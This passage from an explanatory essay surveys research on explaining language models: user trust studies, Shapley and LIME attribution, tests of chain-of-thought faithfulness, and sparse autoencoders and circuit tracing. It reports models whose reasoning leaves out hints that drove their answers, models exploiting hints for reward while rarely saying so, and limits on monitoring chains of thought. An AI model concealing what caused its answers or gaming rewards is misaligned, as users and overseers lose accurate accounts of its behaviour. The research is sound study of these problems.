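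However, 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on a link. When the answer was wrong, those who clicked got the question right 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who didn't. The people who clicked may already have been more careful, so the links may explain only part of the difference. Kim and colleagues also used real, relevant sources, which chatbots do not always provide.

An explanation may draw readers' attention away from the evidence. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) put two source documents next to an AI's verdict on a news claim, so participants could open them without leaving the page. The 208 participants named this evidence as the most useful information they had, whether or not the AI was right. But they used it less often when they also had a written explanation. Those who said they trusted the AI more tended to use the explanation,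 while those who trusted it less tended to use the evidence.

Visible contradictions help people reject wrong answers. Three of Theta's twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One said that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent. People accepted 70% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 83% of those with consistent ones. The comparison is rough because the contradictions were accidental and appeared in only three questions. This benefit also depends on the model making careless mistakes. A better model might still give wrong answers but no longer contradict itself.

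Developers could also make a model's wording reflect how likely its answer is to be right. Steyvers and colleagues simulated this by keeping only the cases in which the model's wording happened to express as much confidence as its probabilities justified. People's confidence then matched the model's accuracy more closely, and they were better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. Their own answers to the exam questions were no more accurate, though. Most people lacked the knowledge to improve on the model's answers. Across the exam experiments, when people overruled the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions.

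An explanation might show a user that an answer is doubtful or help her find a better one, and this result separates the two effects. A patient who learns that a chatbot's answer is doubtful can ask a pharmacist, but Steyvers and colleagues' participants had nobody to ask, so their experiment may understate the value of honest uncertainty. Expressing doubt will also lead people to reject some right answers. In Sun and colleagues' test, adding a hesitant sentence reduced acceptance from 91% to 84%, although the sentence had no connection to whether the reasoning was sound.

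### What people say they want and what they do

People often ask for explanations. Most executives in the survey described earlier considered a record of an AI agent's logic and sources critical. Participants in the study by Sun and colleagues asked for separate steps they could check and for signs of the model's uncertainty. In the study by Kim and colleagues, some participants called a lack of links a "red flag", and 29 said they had overruled Theta because it gave no sources. Explanations can also raise stated trust. *Why Would You Suggest That?* found this effect for AI-written news headlines when people could compare several responses.

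In everyday use, people seem much less demanding. Kim and colleagues point out that millions already use language models for questions about health, science and current events. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) reports that users often rely on the output but rarely check it systematically, and that they fall back on trust when they are uncertain or short of time. It adds that people tend to trust answers with references even when the references are fabricated or irrelevant. Many users may want sources mainly as a sign of quality, which would explain why so few of Kim and colleagues' participants opened them.

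Daily use of a model is evidence that people rely on it, but they can do so without trusting it, so their use doesn't show that they don't need explanations. Many users also think they are already getting explanations. Before their main experiment, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people use ChatGPT. Many of them, especially those who knew little about language models, took its supporting details as an at least partly faithful account of how it had reached the answer. Their willingness to use ChatGPT is therefore weak evidence of whether they would accept a model that they knew nobody could explain.

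### What short experiments leave out

Most of these experiments lasted well under an hour and used models that were wrong far more often than people would tolerate in daily life. Kim and colleagues made Theta wrong half the time to compare right and wrong answers evenly. If a model is wrong on one question in fifty, people may stop checking, or they may notice a bad explanation because it is unusual. An experiment with eight questions cannot show which of these happens. Several studies also used older models, such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, though the experiments with DeepSeek R1 and GPT-5 suggest that the problem persists with newer models.

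The setting of an experiment also affects how carefully people work. Kim and colleagues' participants clicked on sources more often when a researcher was observing them (64%) than when they took part online (26%). More realistic tasks also reveal habits that a quiz does not measure. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) had people solve a quiz, summarise an article and plan a trip with access to a search engine and a chatbot whose answers contained planted errors. A summary in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) gives the number of participants as 77. Those who relied on the chatbot too much often copied whole paragraphs and failed to read the task properly. Some hesitated over a false statement and then accepted it. Explanations are unlikely to help people who do not read the answers closely.

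A short experiment also gives people little time to learn from the model's record, which is the other main basis for warranted trust. Marusich and colleagues told participants after each decision whether they had been right, and people followed the model more often in the income task, where it was more accurate. This pattern fits trust based on results, although the tasks also differed in other ways. Someone who uses the same chatbot at work for a year gets much more of this feedback on some tasks and almost none on others. A lawyer will find out quickly if a cited case does not exist, but may never learn that a summary left out an important clause.

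The most important limit of these experiments is that almost all the explanations were texts a language model had written to support or lead up to its answer, and the researchers did not establish that these texts were faithful. Palod and colleagues report that people in the headline study who saw a single response trusted it equally whether its explanation was genuine or unfaithful. The experiments are therefore good evidence against using a chatbot's own justifications to help people rely on it appropriately. They provide much less evidence about faithful explanations, because to test those, researchers would first need a way to produce them for a large model.

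## Can a single answer be explained by its prompt or by the model's own account?

A faithful explanation of a single answer might come from the prompt or from the model's own account. Input attribution scores how much each part of the prompt contributed to the answer. It is based on what the model does when someone changes the prompt, so it provides evidence about causes, but it takes a lot of computation and is hard to define for long answers. The model's own account may be a justification given after the answer or a chain of thought produced before it. This account is very easy to obtain and reads well, but someone has to test whether it is true.

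### Scoring the words of a prompt

Suppose a user types "Dad collapsed, unconscious" into a chatbot, and a researcher wants to know which words led the chatbot to advise calling an ambulance. She runs the model on every combination of the three words and records the probability of that advice each time. The probabilities in this example are invented.

| Words in the prompt | Probability of the advice |
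|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| Dad | 0% |
| collapsed | 60% |
| unconscious | 72% |
| Dad, collapsed | 84% |
| Dad, unconscious | 90% |
| collapsed, unconscious | 84% |
| All three | 90% |

The simplest method, leave-one-out, removes one word at a time from the full prompt and records how much the probability of the answer drops. Removing "collapsed" changes nothing, so it scores zero, although on its own it raises the probability to 60%. "Dad" and "unconscious" score six points each. The method fails because "collapsed" and "unconscious" carry much the same information, so removing one has little effect while the other remains. Zhao and colleagues note that leave-one-out treats the parts of the input as independent and ignores such overlaps.

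The Shapley value deals with overlaps. Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a way to divide a team's winnings among its players, and here the words are the players. Imagine adding the words to an empty prompt one at a time and noting how far each one raises the probability when it arrives. "Collapsed" adds 60 points if it comes first and nothing if it comes last. The Shapley value is a word's average contribution over all possible orders:

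φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of words, S is a group of words already in the prompt, |S| is the size of that group, and v(S) is the probability with only those words present. The sum runs over every group that leaves out word i. The exclamation mark means a factorial, so 3! is 3 × 2 × 1. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the words in S come before word i. With three words, it is 1/3 when S is empty or holds both other words, and 1/6 when S holds one of them. For "collapsed" this gives:

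1/3 × (60 − 0) + 1/6 × (84 − 0) + 1/6 × (84 − 72) + 1/3 × (90 − 90) = 36

The same calculation gives 45 for "unconscious" and 9 for "Dad". The three values add up to 90, the difference between the results for the full prompt and the empty one. Shapley values always add up to this difference, so a user can read them as shares of it.

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, applies Shapley values to machine-learning models. LIME, the method that exposed the flawed newsgroup classifier, makes copies of the text with random words removed and fits a simple formula to the model's outputs on them, giving more weight to copies closer to the original. In this formula, each word adds or subtracts a fixed amount, and these amounts are the explanation. Unlike Shapley values, they need not add up to the model's actual output.

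Exact Shapley values are infeasible to compute for most real prompts. Each word can be present or absent, so a prompt of n words has 2^n combinations, and the model has to run on all of them. A 3-word prompt needs 8 runs, a 20-word prompt needs 1,048,576, and a 300-word prompt would need about 2 × 10^90.

One remedy is to average over a random sample of perhaps 200 orders instead of every order, which takes about 60,000 runs for a 300-word prompt. The random error shrinks with the square root of the number of orders, so halving it takes four times as many runs. *TokenShapley* (2025) avoids sampling by calculating exact values for a simpler model that finds similar stored examples. How well those values describe the language model depends on how closely the simpler model matches it.

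Another remedy is to group words. If the 300 words form 12 sentences and each sentence counts as one part, 4,096 runs give exact values, but they show only which sentence mattered, not which word. Grouping can also help when a word is repeated. If a job applicant's name appears ten times in her CV, removing one mention leaves nine, so each mention may seem unimportant even if the name decided the outcome. Treating all ten mentions as one part tests whether it did.

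Neither remedy settles how to remove a word. Deleting it can leave text unlike anything in the training data, and the model's reaction to such text may be a poor guide to how it handles normal prompts. The word can instead be replaced with something neutral, but Zhao and colleagues say it is unclear how to choose the replacement. They add that some models stay highly confident even when the remaining words are nonsense.

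### Editing the prompt instead

It is often better to replace a word with a sensible alternative, as the employer did by swapping the names on two CVs. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) automated this kind of test. The software looks for surprising behaviour in a model's responses, and a second model then proposes causes and tests them by editing the prompt.

In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B explained a script containing a function called randomNum(max, min). In 26 of 30 responses, it gave the range of randomNum(10, 2) as 2 to 9, but the function returns numbers from 2 to 11. When the software renamed the two inputs "a" and "b" and changed nothing else, the mistake appeared in 1 of 30 responses. The misleading names had caused the error, and a programmer can act on that explanation.

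The repetitions matter because a model can give different answers to the same prompt. An employer who asks only once with each version of the CVs may see a difference that is due to chance. Karvonen and colleagues also found changes that nobody could sensibly interpret, such as the name of a story's heroine changing from Sarah to Anna after a trivial rewording of the prompt.

An investigation of 5 to 15 edits costs roughly one to two dollars. That is cheap for a developer, but the process is too slow for a user who wants an explanation with every answer. It also finds only causes that the investigating model tests. Karvonen and colleagues expect many of the written explanations to be partly wrong or to miss important causes, so they rely on the measured effect of each edit.

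### What to measure in a long answer

All these methods need a number that goes up or down when the prompt changes. A spam filter outputs one, the probability of spam, but a chatbot writes a paragraph, and it is unclear which number to use. This is partly why Manduchi, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *On the Challenges and Opportunities in Generative AI*, consider older interpretability methods a poor fit for generative models, whose outputs are complex and high-dimensional.

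*Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) scores each word in the prompt by how much more likely the entire response is with that word than with an unknown word in its place. This score is well defined, but it combines the effect on the response's content with the effect on its wording. Suppose the chatbot replies, "Your father needs an ambulance. Call one now." Without "Dad" in the prompt, the model would be unlikely to write "your father", so "Dad" gets a high score, even though it contributed only 9 of the 90 points to the advice itself in the table above.

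The researcher could measure only the probability of "ambulance" after "Your father needs an", but this takes the first four words as given, and they already contain most of the decision. She could instead ask a second model whether each new answer gives the same advice. That comes closest to what the user wants to know, but it requires several answers for every version of the prompt. If each of 12 sentences can be kept or removed, there are 4,096 versions, and at 30 answers per version the model has to write 122,880 answers. The explanation also depends on the second model's judgement.

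Even a perfect attribution to the prompt leaves out what the model learned in training. If someone asks for the capital of Australia, "capital" and "Australia" will get high scores whether the model answers Canberra or Sydney. The scores cannot help the user tell which answer is right, because the mistake comes from that training. Attribution is more useful when the prompt contains the evidence, as with a contract or a patient's notes, because the user can see whether the model relied on the right passage.

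### Attention maps for images

Image generators allow a form of attribution that takes less computation. Many have attention layers, in which each patch of the unfinished picture takes in information from the words of the prompt. Atakishiyev and colleagues give the attention formula for text models, and image generators apply the same formula to patches and words. The network calculates a score for how well the patch matches each word, and a function called softmax turns these scores into positive weights that add up to 1. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 for "husky", "snow" and "the" become weights of 67%, 24% and 9%.

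An attention map colours each image patch by its attention weight for one chosen word, usually averaged over many layers and steps. The map for "husky" typically highlights the dog. Making the map needs no additional runs, because the model calculates the weights anyway.

Zhao and colleagues describe an extensive debate about whether attention weights explain anything. A large weight means a layer took in information from a word, but later layers may not use it. If a generated dog has six legs, the attention map shows which word the legs belong to but doesn't explain why there are six. A better test of a word's influence is to replace it, generate the picture again from the same random noise, and compare the two pictures.

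### Testing a chain of thought

A chain of thought may not show how the model reached its answer, even though it appears before the answer. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) describes three ways this can happen. The model may have already settled on an answer and be writing a justification for it. It may need the extra computation that comes with writing more tokens, while the words do not reflect that computation. Or the exact wording may carry information that a human reader cannot see.

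In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) designed tests for all three. They collected 100 chains of thought per question from an assistant model with 175 billion parameters, using eight sets of multiple-choice questions.

To find justifications written after the fact, researchers cut off a model's reasoning after each sentence and made it answer at once. If the model gives the same answer with no reasoning, or with only one sentence of it, the rest probably made no difference. The researchers also inserted mistakes into the reasoning, and in one example the reasoning did determine the answer. The question said that 30% of a population own a television and that 24% of those owners have at least four, and asked what share of the whole population has at least four. The model correctly calculated that 24% of 30% is 7.2%. When the researchers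 changed 24% to 20% in its reasoning and let it continue, it calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and picked 4.67%.

The table shows four of the eight sets. Its second column gives the share of answers that differed from the final answer when the reasoning stopped early, averaged over all possible stopping points.

| Questions | Answers changed by cutting the reasoning short | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
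|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra word problems (AQuA) | 44% | 28% | 43% |
| Logic questions (LogiQA) | 26% | 42% | 43% |
| Exam questions in 57 subjects (MMLU) | 12% | 68% | 71% |
| Easy school science (ARC Easy) | 2% | 96% | 96% |

On easy science questions, the model almost always gave the answer it would have given without a chain of thought, but on algebra questions its answers relied heavily on the chain of thought. Whether a chain of thought affected the answer therefore depends on the question as well as the model.

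The other two tests gave favorable results for chains of thought. When Lanham and colleagues replaced the reasoning with rows of dots, the model was no more accurate than with no reasoning, so the extra computation alone did not help. When another model reworded the reasoning, accuracy stayed about the same, so the exact wording was not carrying hidden information.

None of these tests can prove that reasoning is faithful, because a model may depend on its written reasoning and still leave out something that mattered. Lanham and colleagues had no independent way to see the model's real reasoning and compare it with the text. Researchers have since built settings in which they know the right explanation, but *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that these are still specific to particular tasks.

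### Planting a hint

Researchers can detect an omission in a model's account if they plant the cause themselves. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably caused the switch, and a faithful account should mention the hint. The disclosure rate is the share of these switches in which the chain of thought mentions the hint.

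Turpin and colleagues introduced this approach in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They added biases to the prompt, for instance by placing the correct answers in worked examples in a pattern. According to Lanham and colleagues' summary, the model's answers followed the bias, but its reasoning gave other grounds for them and did not mention the bias.

The models in that test reasoned only because the prompt told them to. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) repeated the test on models trained to reason at length, using six kinds of hint. In its main results, as reported in Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned a hint that had changed its answer only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. Unfaithful chains of thought tended to be longer than faithful ones, so readers cannot assume that a long explanation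 is faithful. When training had taught models to exploit hints for reward, they mentioned doing so in under 2% of cases.

Young then tested 12 reasoning models with public parameters on 498 questions. Disclosure rates averaged 69.7% and ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. They also depended heavily on the kind of hint.

| What the hint told the model | Disclosure rate |
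|---|---|
| It had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% |
| A tag in the question's data lists this as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| This answer comes from unauthorised access to the answer key | 79.4% |

The models' accounts were most likely to mention hints that amounted to cheating and least likely to mention a tendency to agree with themselves or with an expert. This is unfortunate for ordinary users, whose prompts seldom contain stolen answers but often mention what they or someone important already thinks.

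These percentages measure honesty only roughly. DeepSeek R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test and 39% in Chen's. Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that his judge was more generous about what counts as a mention, and that the model may have changed between the two tests. Changing only the judging method raised the average on the same cases from 69.7% to 82.6%. Comparisons between models in the same test are more reliable than any single figure.

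Many users never see the full chain of thought, and the visible answer mentions the hint much less often. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), Young searched the chain of thought and the visible answer for words related to the hint in 10,506 cases where a model had followed it. Both contained such words in 32.4% of cases, only the chain of thought did in 55.4%, and neither did in 11.8%. In about two thirds of cases, therefore, someone who read only the answer would have found no sign of what had caused it. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned the hint in 93% of its chains of thought but in none of its 819 visible answers.

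Keyword searches miss paraphrases and can count words such as "source" or "evaluation" that appear for other reasons. But the gap between the two texts is too wide to be explained by these errors.

### Is an omission unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that hint tests do not distinguish unfaithful explanations from incomplete ones. A model's computation is spread over billions of numbers, so any readable account has to leave most of it out. A chain of thought that does not mention the professor may still describe reasoning that the model used.

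Zaman and Srivastava tested this with three small models, whose chains of thought failed the hint test at least 80% of the time. Some of the chains that failed passed other tests. In many settings, replacing the reasoning with dots changed the answer for more than 20% of them, which means that the text had influenced the answer. They also found that part of the hint's effect on the answer passed through reasoning that never mentioned the hint, apparently because the hint changed what the model wrote and this in turn changed the answer.

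They also gave the models more attempts. If a model leaves out the hint only for brevity, some of its other attempts should mention it. Google's Gemma-3-4B mentioned the professor hint at least once in 16 attempts almost 90% of the time, while the other two models stayed below 50%. For two less conspicuous kinds of hint, more attempts made little difference.

The 90% figure overstates how often a user would see the model mention the hint, because it covers 16 attempts and a user normally sees one. A model that mentioned the hint in only 13% of its attempts, each independent of the others, would have about a 90% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 attempts (1 − 0.87^16 ≈ 0.9).

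Zaman and Srivastava are right that leaving out a hint does not make the rest of the reasoning false. An incomplete account may be enough for a student who wants to learn a method for solving a problem. But if the name decided the outcome, the applicant who lost out to Anna needs an account that mentions it, whatever researchers call the omission.

### Predicting what the model will do next

Another test of an explanation is whether it helps someone predict the model's behaviour. Suppose a model's output is that a patient probably has heart disease, and it gives his age as the reason. An observer should then expect a different answer for a similar but much younger patient. If the answer stays the same, the explanation was misleading.

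In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) used this method to test 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each model answered yes-or-no questions about topics such as diagnoses, bank customers and moral dilemmas, and explained its answers.

The bank questions, for example, asked whether a customer would respond to a marketing campaign. Five other models then predicted each model's answer to a slightly different case, first without its explanation and then with it. Mayne and colleagues measured how much of the possible improvement the explanation delivered:

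gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If predictions are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 80% with it, the gain is 0.10 / 0.30, or 33%. The actual gains ranged from 11% to 37%. The models' reasoning texts led to the same conclusion as their explanations to users. A model's own explanation also improved predictions more than an explanation from another model that had given the same answer, even when the other model was stronger. A model's explanations therefore seem to contain some information about that model that another model's explanations lack.

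Between 5% and 15% of explanations, depending on the model, led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car continue towards four men rather than swerve into four women, and its explanation cited a preference for not intervening. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve into the men, contrary to that explanation.

This is the best recent evidence in favour of self-explanations, but it comes from short descriptions with a handful of facts and two possible answers, which are simpler than real conversations. When Karvonen and colleagues ran their software on reasoning models, they found many behaviours whose cause was hard to predict even from the visible chain of thought. They also trained models to predict whether an edit to the prompt would change their own answer, and the models improved even on kinds of prompt they had not been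 trained on. A user might one day get a useful reply to "Would you have chosen Anna under another name?"

People cannot tell which of a model's explanations are helpful by how convincing they seem. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) found no correlation between how plausible an explanation seemed and how well it helped people predict the model's other answers.

### Larger and smaller models

Lanham and colleagues are often cited for finding that larger models reason less faithfully. They measured faithfulness by how often models changed their answer after writing out their reasoning. On seven of the eight sets of questions, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer more often than one with 175 billion. Models with fewer than 13 billion parameters gained little or nothing from reasoning, probably because they could not yet use it. On addition problems, where the researchers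 could control the difficulty, the answer changed less often as the model got larger or the sums got easier.

This measures how much a model relies on its written reasoning, which is not quite the same as faithfulness. A large model that can add two numbers without writing anything down will give the same answer with or without written working, and that working may still describe the addition correctly. Lanham and colleagues themselves accept that reasoning produced after the model has settled on an answer can be faithful. Tests of other properties give different results.

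| Study | What it measured | Result as models get larger |
|---|---|---|
| Lanham and colleagues | How often reasoning changes the answer | Falls from 13 to 175 billion parameters on seven of eight sets |
| Young | How often reasoning mentions a hint that the model followed | No clear trend across 12 models |
| Mayne and colleagues | How much explanations help to predict other answers | Rises in two families of public models, no clear trend in commercial ones |

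In Young's first study, model size explained only about 7% of the variation in disclosure between models. QwQ and OLMo-3.1, which both have 32 billion parameters, disclosed hints 56% and 81% of the time, so training seems to matter more. The larger OLMo model disclosed hints in its chain of thought more often than the smaller one (81% against 57%), but it also omitted them from its visible answer more often.

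Mayne and colleagues found that the smallest Qwen 3 model (0.6 billion parameters) gave highly misleading explanations 15% of the time, compared with 7% for the 32-billion-parameter version. They suggest that weak models explain themselves badly and that size stops mattering much beyond a modest level of ability. Together, these results suggest that larger models can do more without writing out their reasoning, but they do not show that self-explanations get less faithful with scale.

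### When the model has to write it down

That suggestion is relevant to the main defence of chains of thought. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) concede that reasoning text is an incomplete record, but argue that it is informative when a task is too hard for the model to do without writing out its reasoning. They distinguish between cases where a model needs to think out loud and cases where it only tends to.

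During one run of a language model, information passes only from earlier layers to later ones. It can return to an earlier layer only if the model writes a token, which enters the network at the first layer in the next run. A calculation with more consecutive steps than one run allows must therefore pass through the written text. Similarly, a person can multiply 7 by 8 in her head but needs paper to multiply two seven-digit numbers, and the paper then shows some of what she did.

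Lanham's results fit this. The model relied most on its reasoning in algebra, where it got only 28% of the questions right without reasoning. For a long proof or a complicated calculation, a user has good reason to think that the text contains steps the model used, and can often check them.

Korbak and colleagues claim only that some of the reasoning must appear in the text, and other relevant reasoning may be missing from it. A model could in principle use words in ways that people cannot decode, although models tend to use words as people do because they learn from human writing. The argument also depends on the design of the network, and some researchers are working on designs that do more of their reasoning without text.

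The range of tasks that require written reasoning is also shrinking. Davies and Bearman quote OpenAI's statement that the set of tasks GPT-6 Astra can complete without a chain of thought "is greatly expanded". *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates that, without writing out any reasoning, the model probably completes half of the tasks that would take a person 15 to 40 minutes, though that length could be as short as 8 minutes or as long as an hour.

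A person can easily choose between two CVs, or check whether two drugs are safe together, in less time than that. For such questions, a user can no longer assume that the model needed the reasoning it displays, and the developers' own tests do not establish whether it did. Davies and Bearman found that Anthropic and OpenAI publish some measurements of faithfulness, each using its own methods, and that no leading developer reports a set of tests covering all three ways a chain of thought can mislead.

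## What can researchers read inside a large model?

If someone asks Claude how it added 36 and 59, it describes the usual school method of adding the last digits and carrying the 1. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that one path inside the model instead estimated the rough size of the sum, another worked out its last digit, and the two combined to give 95. Claude's explanation was plausible but unfaithful to its actual calculation, which could only be discovered by looking inside the model.

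*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) divides this kind of work into three steps. Researchers split the network into parts, propose what each part does, and test the proposals. Neurons, the obvious parts to start with, are hard to interpret.

### Why single neurons are hard to read

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. An engineer who sees one activate cannot tell which of those things triggered it. According to the superposition hypothesis, this happens because a model stores more concepts than it has neurons, so it has to spread each concept over several of them.

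Suppose a layer has only two neurons but needs to store three concepts: dogs, taxes and France. Its activation is a pair of numbers, which can be drawn as an arrow on a sheet of paper. Two concepts could have a neuron each. To fit three, the network can give each concept its own direction, 120 degrees from the other two:

dogs = (1, 0), taxes = (−0.5, 0.87), France = (−0.5, −0.87)

A later layer measures how strongly a concept is present by multiplying each number in the activation by the matching number in that concept's direction and adding up the results.

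| Concepts present | Activation | Reading for dogs | Reading for taxes | Reading for France |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Dogs and taxes | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The −0.5 readings in the first row are interference, since the text isn't about taxes or France. The network can remove them by setting negative numbers to zero, which many networks do anyway. It can't repair the other two rows. When dogs and taxes occur together, each appears at half strength, and when all three occur together they cancel out, so the text seems to be about none of them.

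Superposition therefore works well only for concepts that rarely appear together. If each of the three appears independently in 1% of tokens, two or more appear together in about 0.03% of tokens. That rises to 50% if each appears in half of all tokens. Most concepts are rare, so a network can gain more from storing extra ones than it loses to interference.

The example also shows why the neurons are unreadable. The first neuron outputs 1 for dogs and −0.5 for both taxes and France, and the second outputs 0.87 for taxes and −0.87 for France, so neither stands for a single concept. Real layers have thousands of neurons, which leaves room for a huge number of directions that are almost at right angles to each other and interfere only a little.

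Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained tiny networks on artificial data and found that the networks arranged rare concepts in this way, sometimes in triangles. Superposition remains a hypothesis for large models, and some researchers argued anew in 2026 for reading neurons directly. But most of the methods below assume that a concept is a direction, so researchers have to find the directions first.

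### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that looks for these directions. It has two halves. The encoder turns an activation x into a much longer list of feature strengths f, most of them zero, and the decoder tries to rebuild the activation from that list:

f = ReLU(W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂f + b₂

W₁, W₂, b₁ and b₂ are numbers that training adjusts, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. Each column of W₂ is the direction of one feature. Training minimises this loss:

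loss = |x − x̂|² + λ × (sum of all the strengths in f)

The first term is the reconstruction error, which measures how far the rebuilt activation is from the original. The second is a sparsity penalty, which adds to the loss for every active feature, with a weight λ that the researcher chooses. Training could reduce this penalty without making f sparser, by shrinking f and enlarging the directions to compensate. Researchers have to prevent this, for instance by fixing the length of each direction.

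The penalty matters because there are many ways to rebuild the same activation. In the example above, "dogs" at strength 1 gives (1, 0). So does "dogs" at strength 2 plus "taxes" and "France" at strength 1 each, because the extra amounts cancel. Both have no reconstruction error, but the penalty is λ for the first and 4λ for the second, so training favours the first, which a person would also find simpler.

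A researcher or another language model labels an SAE feature after reading the passages that activate it most strongly.

In 2024, two companies applied the method to commercial models. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues trained SAEs with up to 34 million features on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. One feature responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to photographs of it. When the researchers fixed this feature at ten times its highest normal value and asked the model about its physical form, the model replied that it was the bridge. Other features responded to bugs in code, flattery or deception. The researchers had done more than find patterns in numbers, because changing a feature changed the model's behaviour in a way that fitted the feature's label.

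The same work showed how much an SAE can miss. SAE reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, so up to 35% was missing. On this measure, always guessing the average activation scores 0% and a perfect copy scores 100%. About two thirds of the features in the largest SAE stayed inactive throughout a sample of ten million tokens. Although the model could list every London borough, the researchers found features for only about 60% of them.

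In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI measured how much GPT-4's performance depends on what an SAE fails to capture. They trained an SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4, then ran GPT-4 on the SAE's reconstructions instead of its real activations. GPT-4's loss rose to that of a model trained with about a tenth of the computation. The rise may well have been small, since by the loss formula given earlier, cutting the computation to a tenth would raise Chinchilla's loss by only about 4%. But it means that the features describe a noticeably weaker model than the one people use. Rudin's complaint about explanations that only approximate a model applies here, though researchers can at least measure the gap.

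### Tracing a circuit

A list of active features shows which concepts are present but not how they lead to an answer. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, developed a method for following those steps, the attribution graph. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used it on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model. A graph explains one token of output, and the researchers build it as follows:

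1. They train a transcoder, a relative of the SAE. An SAE rebuilds the activation it was given, whereas a transcoder takes what goes into the model's neurons and predicts what comes out, so its features can stand in for the neurons. The one for Haiku had 30 million features.
2. They run the prompt and add back whatever the transcoder got wrong as "error nodes", which nobody can interpret. They also copy the model's attention patterns, which determine how information moves between tokens.
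3. They calculate how much each active feature contributes to each later one, by multiplying its strength by the weight that connects them. If "Texas" has strength 2 and its connection to "say Austin" has weight 0.3, it contributes 0.6.
4. They remove the features and connections that matter least. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and reduces the share of behaviour explained by 20%.
5. They group similar features by hand, and then suppress or add features in the original model to see whether its output changes as the graph predicts.

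Haiku completed one prompt, "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", with "Austin". It might have memorised the answer from a similar sentence or worked out the state first. The graph showed "Dallas" features activating "Texas" features, which combined with "capital" features to produce "Austin". The graph also showed a direct connection from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model used a shortcut as well.

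Lindsey and colleagues then tested this on Haiku itself. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for saying a capital, it completed the sentence with something that was not a capital. When they replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features from a prompt about Oakland, it answered "Sacramento". Replacing a by-product of the calculation would not have changed the answer in this way, so this is good evidence that the model used the intermediate step. No text that Haiku wrote could have shown that step, because the whole calculation took place before the next token.

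### How often it works

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even for those prompts, a graph captures only a small fraction of what the model does. The published cases are successes that the researchers chose, so they show that certain mechanisms exist, but not how common they are.

The work is also slow. Anthropic reported in 2025 that a person needed a few hours to understand a circuit, even for prompts of a few dozen words. After automatic pruning, a graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections. A 300-word answer has about 400 tokens, and each token needs its own graph, so at two hours per graph a full account would take one person 20 working weeks. Many tokens would be routine, but someone would have to identify them before skipping them.

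Every graph leaves out some of the model's behaviour. Because the researchers copy the attention patterns, a graph shows what information moved from one token to another but not why. The error nodes hide an unknown amount more. Without error nodes, Ameisen and colleagues' best replacement for an 18-layer test model chose the same next token as the original on only 50% of prompts. They left out prompts on which the original was wrong or more than 80% confident, so the two models probably agree more often on ordinary text.

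A replacement can also reach the right output through steps that the original model doesn't use. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tests this on a toy model whose workings are known. The kind of transcoder that Anthropic used could turn a multi-step calculation into a sum of single steps, and the sparsity penalty encouraged this because it favours short descriptions. There is some early evidence of the same problem in real language models. Tests on the original model are therefore essential, and Lindsey and colleagues treat changes in its output as the most important check. The Dallas circuit passed, but most users of a graph would have to take such tests on trust.

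Other groups have at least rebuilt the tools. Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen list versions for several open models with 1 to 4 billion parameters. These models are far smaller than those behind leading chatbots.

### Why some teams changed course in 2025

If researchers could fully reverse-engineer a model, they could predict what it would do in untested situations. By 2025, some researchers had concluded that full reverse-engineering was too distant a goal to guide their work.

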